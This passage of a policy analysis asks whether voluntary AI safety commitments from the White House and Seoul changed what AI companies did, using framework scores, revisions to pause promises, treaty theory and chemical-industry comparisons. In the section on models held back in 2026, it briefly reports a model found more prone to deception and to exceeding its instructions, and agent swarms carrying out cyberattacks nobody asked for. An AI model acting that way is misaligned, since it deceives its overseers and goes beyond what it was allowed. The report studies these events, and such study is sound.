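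Only the clause on outside input into thresholds went beyond both frameworks, and companies largely ignored it in what they wrote. Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve published frameworks for signs that companies had sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and nearly all scored zero. Google's scored 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums. Companies may have consulted their governments without writing it down, but they could also cite the words "as appropriate" as an excuse not to consult them. Anthropic added outside experts to its policy in October 2024, five months after Seoul, but only to comment on its assessments of models and safeguards.

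### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues did their assessment at SaferAI, first published it in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every one. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. They scored vague wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will".

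| Company | Framework before signing | Overall score | Score for the promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 50% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 50% |
| G42 | No | 24% | 25% or less |
| Meta | No | 21% | 50% |
| Google | Yes | 20% | 25% or less |
| Amazon | No | 18% | 25% or less |
| Microsoft | No | 18% | 25% or less |
| Nvidia | Not established | 16% | 25% or less |
| xAI | No | 16% | 50% |
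| Magic | Yes | 11% | 25% or less |
| Naver | No | 10% | 25% or less |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 25% or less |

The median score was 18%. The three companies that had frameworks when they signed in May 2024 averaged 29%. The seven that wrote their first one afterwards averaged 16%, even though they could read the earlier frameworks before writing their own. The comparison is slightly unfair to the seven, because the three had revised their frameworks by the time of the scoring. G42's third place also calls for caution, because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses.

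The 18% score is measured against a standard taken from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The researchers call this standard aspirational. A company could do everything the Seoul text required and still score badly, so the scores don't show which companies kept the promise.

It is fairer to compare each company with what its competitors had managed. If one company scores 80% for its thresholds and nothing for its audits, and another scores the reverse, both average 40%, but a third company that copied the first's thresholds and the second's audits would score 80%. Stelling and colleagues did this calculation for all 65 criteria and got 54%, three times the median. Every practice counted in that figure was already in at least one company's published framework.

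So the low-scoring companies could have improved a lot by copying what others already did. The leaders could have improved too, with Anthropic gaining 20 points. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five developers with the strongest models. Naver scored 90% for board oversight, against 25% for Anthropic, and G42 was the only company with a proper management risk committee.

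Companies had the most room to improve in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best practices from all the others would have scored 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so a company that lacks them has probably chosen not to have them. In risk analysis, copying the best practices would have scored only 39%. Scores there are low partly because nobody has a good way to calculate how likely a given model is to cause a catastrophe.

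Some smaller companies may have scored high because their models are far from dangerous. A developer can easily promise annual audits and strict limits if it doesn't expect to reach those limits soon. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If this is right, 54% is too high an estimate of what a company at the frontier could comfortably adopt.

The scores for the promise to halt are the most relevant to Seoul, because all of these companies had accepted its clause on not developing or deploying a model. Eight of the twelve then wrote frameworks that scored 25% or less for a clear policy of stopping. The four that scored higher still left gaps. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes dangers that another company's model already makes possible. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. Most companies did better at setting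 out who decides whether to go ahead with a model and how, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

These scores rate only documents, so they would be too low for a company with careful staff and a thin framework, and too high for one that ignores a detailed framework. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but published no safety report for Grok 4. Its February 2025 draft had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the full version of the framework in August no longer contained them. The draft was meant for future models, so it may not have covered Grok 4, but xAI removed the limits just when they might have mattered.

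### How companies loosened the promise to halt

The three companies that had written the promise first all changed it later.

| Company | Date | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did |
| Google | September 2025 | May weigh how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose | No clear reason for this change |
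| Anthropic | February 2026 | No longer promises to pause regardless of what rivals do | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |

Under the conditions OpenAI attached to its new clause, it must confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment before relaxing anything, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also retained its promise to "halt further development" of models with the most dangerous abilities until it had adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether the conditions are met, and they can do so without the company's safety advisory group.

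Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's framework and found that several passages had become vaguer. One threshold had referred to AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The company presented the update as a strengthening, and it did cover more kinds of danger than any other framework in the study, but that doesn't explain why the existing thresholds had to become less precise.

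Anthropic had been loosening parts of its policy before 2026, and published its reasons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes since 2023. In October 2024 the company extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because it found that constant testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the level of ability it had in mind was not dangerous enough to require them.

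In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model. That argument is reasonable, but the timing still invites suspicion, because a company is most tempted to change a rule just before complying with it becomes difficult.

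By then Anthropic's policy already had an exception for competitors. If another company built dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception the general approach. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

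Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, that developer loses its influence and its ability to study the strongest models, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

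This argument has some merit. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. Its new model would raise it by 5 in 1,000, so the company has to hold it back. Then a rival releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards. Anyone who wants help with a weapon can now get it from the rival, so releasing the first company's model might add only 0.5 in 1,000. Keeping it off the market would cost the company a great deal and protect almost nobody.

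If every company reasons this way, the rule restrains only the first developer to reach a dangerous ability. Once that developer gives in or misjudges its own model, the rest are free to follow. Stelling and colleagues make the same objection, that one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the others. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both points seem right, which is a good reason for a rule that binds all developers at once.

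The commentator thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the February revision broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now regarded any developer's safety promises as worthless. The charge of broken commitments is mostly fair when the revision is compared with the 2023 policy. Anthropic had always said it would revise the document, but a reader of the first version would not have guessed that the promise to pause depended on what rivals did.

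Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul promise is less clear. Its policy lets it proceed when absolute risk is high if rivals pose similar risks, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to hold back any model whose risks stay above the thresholds. Anthropic could answer that Seoul let it choose its thresholds, so it may count only the risk it adds itself. That reading would make the clause much weaker, but the wording doesn't rule it out. Anthropic also explained its change in public, as the Seoul text requires.

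The later versions still promise to delay, but only for models that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
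| One competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so. In exchange for the weaker promise, the company must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Google and xAI offered nothing comparable when they loosened their frameworks.

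### The models that companies held back in 2026

Despite this loosening, two companies held models back in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of OpenAI's own standards (The News International, 2026: *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

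This is a costly decision of the kind the Seoul clause describes, and it is better evidence of restraint than any framework. But OpenAI invoked its own standard for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Seoul commitments influenced the decision, or that the model had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework.

Two months later, Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which chief executive Dario Amodei gave the reasons. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race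 where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company announced two other restraints at the same time. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that wait could be extended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

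The paragraph on the training delay does not mention Seoul, and neither does the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two much more recent reasons for the company's change of view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The government text that Amodei (2026) cites in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in connection with outside evaluators, is the newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

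Anthropic dropped the promise that might have required it to delay a model, then delayed one anyway nine months later. This counts against the idea that companies hold back only when a written promise forces them to. It doesn't prove that the promises were useless. The models of 2024 gave companies fewer reasons to stop, and years of writing frameworks may have made a delay easier to propose inside the company. But the link to Seoul is weak, because recent incidents and the companies' own fears explain both decisions without it.

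Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Amodei did not define the "higher standard" in that paragraph, so an outsider could not tell from it in January whether the company had met the standard.

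Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for its decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same objection applies to the Seoul clause. Anthropic has partly addressed it by giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can tell much better than the public whether a delay is real, but the company still decides when the delay ends.

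## What each method of comparison can show

Political scientists were debating how to judge treaty promises decades before governments asked AI companies for commitments. In the early 1990s, several of them found that countries mostly keep the treaties they sign, even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that high compliance may only mean that the treaties required little.

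### Agreements that ask for little

Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that hasn't cut them. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

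An agreement's depth, in their terms, is how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what members would have done, so they suggest substituting either what members were doing when they signed or what members would have been doing later if their earlier rate of change had continued. The two can give different answers. Suppose a company has 10 safety testers when it signs, has been adding 5 a year and promises to have 15 within a year. The promise looks deep by the first measure because it adds 5 testers, but by the second it adds none, because the company was already on course to have 15.

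Their model also suggests why promises without penalties tend to be shallow. In its example, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. The threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't protect one that cuts them by more than about 37%, because cheating becomes too profitable. The AI promises had no formal penalties, so under the model, companies would keep the easy clauses and abandon the demanding ones. This fits the promise to halt dangerous models fairly well, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all loosened it with competitors in mind. But that is only one clause, and the companies also gave other reasons.

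The scholars whom Downs and colleagues were criticising blame broken treaties on ambiguous wording, limited capacity and changed circumstances more than on deliberate cheating. This explanation also fits part of the AI record. The White House text was vague enough for careful scorers to disagree about it, and Inflection had lost most of its staff before it failed to publish a safety framework. Downs and colleagues accept that there is nothing wrong with a shallow agreement in itself, but they object to treating compliance as proof that an agreement changed anything.

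### Members who already complied

Even a demanding agreement can attract mostly members who already meet its demands. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had signed restricted these payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for countries that had not.

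The gap of 50 percentage points may overstate the promise's effect. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons, which allowed for measurable differences between countries, still found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But the IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. In those last years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

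She then tried to allow for causes that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain countries. On this view, the treaty mainly separated countries that were already inclined to comply from those that were not.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method, which relies on strong assumptions, and argued that selection explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

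Their theoretical point is convincing, and two signatories of the Seoul commitments illustrate it. Magic signed seven months after publishing its framework, which looks like screening. xAI released a draft of its framework on the opening day of the Paris summit, which looks like an effect of the promise.

Some countries may have lifted their restrictions so that they could sign the treaty. If so, the treaty changed their behaviour, but the change came before the signature and looks like screening in the data. Similarly, Google published its framework four days before Seoul, and the date doesn't show whether it did so because of the commitments or would have done so anyway.

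### Text against practice on the signing date

The most direct way to tell whether a clause asked for anything new is to compare its wording with what each company was doing when it signed. This doesn't require guessing the companies' motives or predicting what they would have done later.

A document can prove that a company did something, but hardly ever that it didn't. OpenAI's safety report of March 2023 shows that the company had used outside testers before July, but no document shows that Amazon or Inflection had not. The method therefore identifies commitments that codified existing practice much more reliably than it identifies new demands. Researchers will find too many new demands if they treat a missing record as proof that a company did not do something, and too few if they look only at companies that publish a lot.

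Choosing the baseline date is also difficult, because the White House and the companies had been negotiating since May 2023. It would help to record two baselines, one from before the talks and one from the day of signing. OpenAI's bug bounty of April 2023 predates both. Microsoft announced labels for its AI images in May, around the start of the talks or during them, so the case for calling that decision independent is a little weaker.

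This comparison doesn't show what companies did after they signed. Most of the later White House signatories apparently ignored the clause on bug bounties, although it asked them for something new. A clause that only codified an existing practice might still have stopped a company from dropping that practice two years later.

### Scores after signing

The most thorough study of the White House commitments is the scoring exercise by Wang and colleagues. It uses 30 yes-or-no indicators, with between two and seven for each of the eight commitments.

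They first collected the companies' main documents, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They then looked for more by asking Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit each indicator. They counted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks.

The two independent scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team discussed and decided the rest. The companies ended up with just over half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers' initial agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Differences of one or two points between companies mean little, but the gaps between groups are much larger.

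| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. The average depends somewhat on the weighting. Public reporting has seven indicators and bug bounties have two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much in a company's total. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 49%.

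The averages also include 35 points that companies received automatically, for labels on AI-made media or, in Palantir's case, for security. Leaving these out of both the points received and the points possible lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 49.7%. The July group's average falls only to 68%, but the September group's falls to 38%, so the real gap is probably wider than the published one.

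The two groups signed only about two months apart, and both had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so that gap is weak evidence that companies improve the longer a promise binds them. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better, which is a screening explanation in von Stein's terms.

The July group's membership supports their suggestion. The group is the six members of the Frontier Model Forum plus Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September average. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI and Google, so signing early evidently wasn't enough to produce a high score. The other six are much larger or were closer to the frontier, and they had more staff to test models and write about the tests.

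The study can't show whether any company changed, because there are no scores for the day of signing. Suppose a company scored 70% at the end of 2024. Its score might have risen from 40% in July 2023, stayed at 70% or fallen from 90%. The promise would look successful in the first case, irrelevant in the second and possibly broken in the third.

The search period makes this worse. It began more than six months before the first companies signed, so practices older than the promise could earn points. OpenAI's two points for bug bounties, for example, rest on its announcement of a programme it launched in April 2023, before it signed. The study's reference list also includes posts by Meta from 2022 about climate change and AI education. Counting such evidence suits the study's aim, which was to find out whether companies were doing what they had promised. It is a problem only if readers take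 the scores as a measure of what the promise achieved.

Scores like these can show which companies lag on a clause and where the public has no evidence. The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the safety frameworks have a similar limit, because they can't show how much of each framework resulted from the Seoul commitments. But companies had published successive versions, so the researchers could at least measure some change.

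Another team could still produce the missing White House baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to documents published by 21 July 2023, since Wang and colleagues have released their search scripts and the sources they compiled. The team would have to use archived copies, because companies often remove old pages, and would miss anything companies had not yet disclosed. Even an incomplete baseline would show which points the July signatories could already have earned when they signed.

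### Before and after

A second measurement can show change. For example, seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories published their first safety framework after signing.

Some of the companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit might have done so anyway. One way to allow for this is to project the earlier trend, the second measure of depth that Downs and colleagues propose. Three of the sixteen companies published frameworks in the eight months from September 2023 to May 2024. At the same pace, about three more would have done so in the nearly nine months before the Paris summit. Seven more did so by then or shortly afterwards, so the promise may account for about four of them. On the stricter count, which leaves out xAI and Cohere, it may account for about two.

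Three frameworks are weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have been the companies keenest on the idea, in which case publication would have slowed after them. It might instead have sped up, since a framework is easier to write with three to copy. The trend also doesn't account for developments after May 2024, including the drafting of the European code of practice.

Measurements also have to stay the same from one round to the next, and those in the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed. A simple question, such as whether a framework exists, is much easier to repeat consistently than a detailed score.

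### Signatories against a comparison group

The usual way to use a comparison group of developers that never signed is a calculation called difference-in-differences:

*Estimated effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)*

The first bracket is the total change among the companies that signed. The second is the change among those that did not, which serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the promise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the change that might be due to signing.

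Take the thirteen Seoul signatories that had no safety framework in May 2024. By definition their starting rate is 0%, and seven of them later published one, so their rate afterwards is 54%. Now imagine ten similar developers that did not sign and had no framework either, and suppose that two of them published one in the same period. Those ten companies are invented, because no such group exists. Their rate rises from 0% to 20%, and the estimated effect is:

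*(54% − 0%) − (20% − 0%) = 34 percentage points*

Among thirteen companies, 34 percentage points is between four and five frameworks. The promise would account for those, and companies would have published the other two or three without it.

With so few companies, chance could produce much of this difference. Suppose the promise had no effect and nine of the 23 companies were going to publish regardless. If the 13 signatories had been chosen at random, they would still have led by at least this much about one time in nine.

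A more serious problem is that real companies were not chosen at random to sign. Difference-in-differences works even if the groups start at different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the promise. The table lists three reasons, among possible others, to doubt that assumption here and shows how each could affect the 34-point estimate. Its figures are invented, except for the date of Google's framework.

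| Problem | Supposed facts | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Companies willing to sign were keener on safety, and 40% of them would have published anyway | 14 points |
| Anticipation | Google published its framework because the summit was coming, so it belongs among the companies that changed | 37 points |
| Spillover | Half of the non-signatories that published did so because Seoul had made frameworks normal | 44 points |

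Selection is probably the most important of the three. A company that dislikes the idea of a framework is unlikely to promise one in front of several governments, so the developers that refused are a poor guide to what those that accepted would have done without the commitment. Accounting for selection more than halves the estimate in this example.

Anticipation, by contrast, makes the effect look smaller, because companies that act early in response to a commitment are counted as having acted before it. If Google published its framework in response to the summit, then eight of the fourteen signatories without a framework published one, which raises the signatories' rate to 57%. Spillover also hides part of the effect, because the commitment changes the behavior of the non-signatories used for comparison. Magic may be an example, since it published its framework after the Seoul summit but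 before it signed.

The choice of comparison group matters even more than these corrections. If DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had published a framework, represent all non-signatories, the estimated effect is the full 54 points. But both are Chinese companies, subject to different laws from most of the thirteen. The only Chinese company among the thirteen, Zhipu, had not published a framework either, so comparing Zhipu with DeepSeek and Alibaba gives an effect of zero. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the first compares companies in different countries and the second uses only three companies.

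The White House promises are even harder to test this way. Nearly every large American developer eventually signed them, which left few companies for comparison, and few of those resembled Google or Microsoft.

### Testimony from companies and officials

Testimony is the most direct evidence of a company's reasons, but also the easiest to distort, because only the people who made a decision know why they made it.

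In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed at the White House, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them how they had addressed each commitment. According to Wang and colleagues, all but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers. Heikkilä found evidence of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarks, and of investment in safety research. She found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing reports on models.

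Wang and colleagues later reached broadly similar conclusions from public documents, which makes both accounts more credible as descriptions of what companies were doing. But the similar findings don't help much to show whether the commitments caused that work. A company asked "How have you addressed this commitment?" can list anything that fits, including work it began before it signed. The survey would have been far more useful on this point if every answer had included the date the work began.

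The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, also wrote to companies about their promises, asking for a written statement of "the specific actions your company has taken to align with them" (Brennan Center, 2025). This wording encourages a company to present everything it does as a response to its promises. The request also covered an accord on AI in elections and a letter from Senator Mark Warner, so a company could cite one project under several headings.

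Wang and colleagues found that at least eight of the sixteen White House signatories had published something, without being asked, about how they were keeping their promises. The researchers sometimes disagreed with these statements and found many of them vague and unsupported. They warned that a company which simply declares its promises kept undermines the whole exercise. They preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, making it easier to check whether a promise has any action behind it. But because the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts overlap, one action may appear under all three, and readers can't tell which promise prompted it, if any did.

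Companies have reasons to overstate or understate how much a promise influenced them. Crediting the promise pleases the government that asked for it and may make a law seem unnecessary. But a company can present itself as responsible from the start if it denies that the promise had any influence. Officials also have a reason to overstate the influence, because they want their initiative to have worked.

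Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. White House officials had an interest in calling their list new, so their admission that some companies already followed parts of it is good evidence that the list codified some existing practice. ABEJA's governance lead admitted that the OECD's questions had exposed gaps, and that admission deserves more weight than Meta's announcement linking its security tests to the White House commitments.

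Companies' private records, which outsiders rarely see, would be better evidence than any of these methods can provide. An email from June 2023 proposing a bug bounty "because the White House wants one" would be strong evidence that the promise mattered, while a January 2023 budget that already funded the bounty would be strong evidence against that.

### What these methods found in the chemical industry

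Researchers have tested older voluntary programmes with much better data. Since 1987, American law has required many factories to report their annual releases of certain toxic chemicals, whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme. Economists can therefore compare members with non-members, in some cases using data from before a programme began.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow shared codes on safety and pollution, but in the early years the association did not require outside checks or punish members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence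 that the programme had sped up improvement among its members, who were improving more slowly than non-members.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), reached an even less favourable result. It examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, weighted each chemical by toxicity and corrected for the kind of company that chose to join. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Because pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year over the same period, a simple before-and-after comparison could easily have made Responsible Care appear to reduce pollution.

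In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part, and the agency announced that releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early. But the agency measured the fall from 1988, so cuts made before the programme began counted towards the target. A search for AI safety practices has the same flaw if it counts practices that companies adopted before they signed the commitments.

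Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants in the chemical industry with companies that had declined to join. After correcting for selection, they credited the programme with a fall of about 28% in participants' releases between 1991 and 1993. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, weighted the chemicals by toxicity and left out two that companies had to phase out by law because they damage the ozone layer. With these changes, she found no such reduction in the chemical industry.

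The safety frameworks raise a problem similar to that of the ozone chemicals. A company that stops using a chemical just before a ban may be keeping a voluntary promise or preparing for the law, and a company that published a framework in early 2025 may have done so partly with the European Union's AI Act in mind. Researchers can fairly easily drop two chemicals from a list of 17, but they can't remove the Act's influence from a framework in the same way.

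None of this proves that the AI promises failed. Companies want to avoid the expense of cutting pollution, whereas testing a model can also improve the product. The AI pledges were also far more public, and involved a handful of famous companies instead of hundreds of little-known ones. The chemical studies do show how much an answer can depend on the method, even with yearly figures for thousands of plants. Nobody can estimate the effect of the AI promises exactly with sixteen companies, no common measurements and no baseline.

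### The record that was missing

A short statement from each company on the day it signed would have settled much of the argument. The company would have written down, clause by clause, what it was already doing, when it had started and which models this covered. It would also have listed any changes it had already approved or paid for. A year later, it would have answered the same questions.

The table shows how such a record might look for an invented company.

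| Clause | On signing | A year later | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test new models | Yes, since 2022 | Yes | Codification |
| Rewards for reporting unsafe answers | No, and no plans | Yes, since March | New demand, met |
| Programme to detect insider threats | No, but approved in April | Yes, since October | New demand, but the change was already planned |
| Reports on effects on society | No, and no plans | No | New demand, not met |

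The list of plans is the most valuable part because it distinguishes the reward scheme from the insider-threat programme. Both were missing at signing and present a year later, but only the reward scheme is a good candidate for additionality. This isn't proof, since a customer or a new law might have led the company to adopt the scheme. Collecting the same statements from a few developers that had not signed would help to check for such other causes.

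Companies could exaggerate what they were doing at the start to look responsible, or understate it to show progress later. Tying their answers to a date limits both, because a former employee or a leaked document might expose a false statement, and a government could check a few answers against internal records. Companies could give the government details that would help a thief, such as how they store their model weights, in confidence, while the public saw only a yes or no.

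The transparency report that Wang and colleagues recommend, due six months after a commitment, would partly serve this purpose. But a company writing it then would have to reconstruct what it was doing before the commitment, already knowing which answer would look best. It would be better for the government to collect the first statement before the announcement, while it can still leave a company off the list for refusing.

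This would have been a realistic request, since the same seven companies had given the British government written accounts of their safety policies by October 2023.
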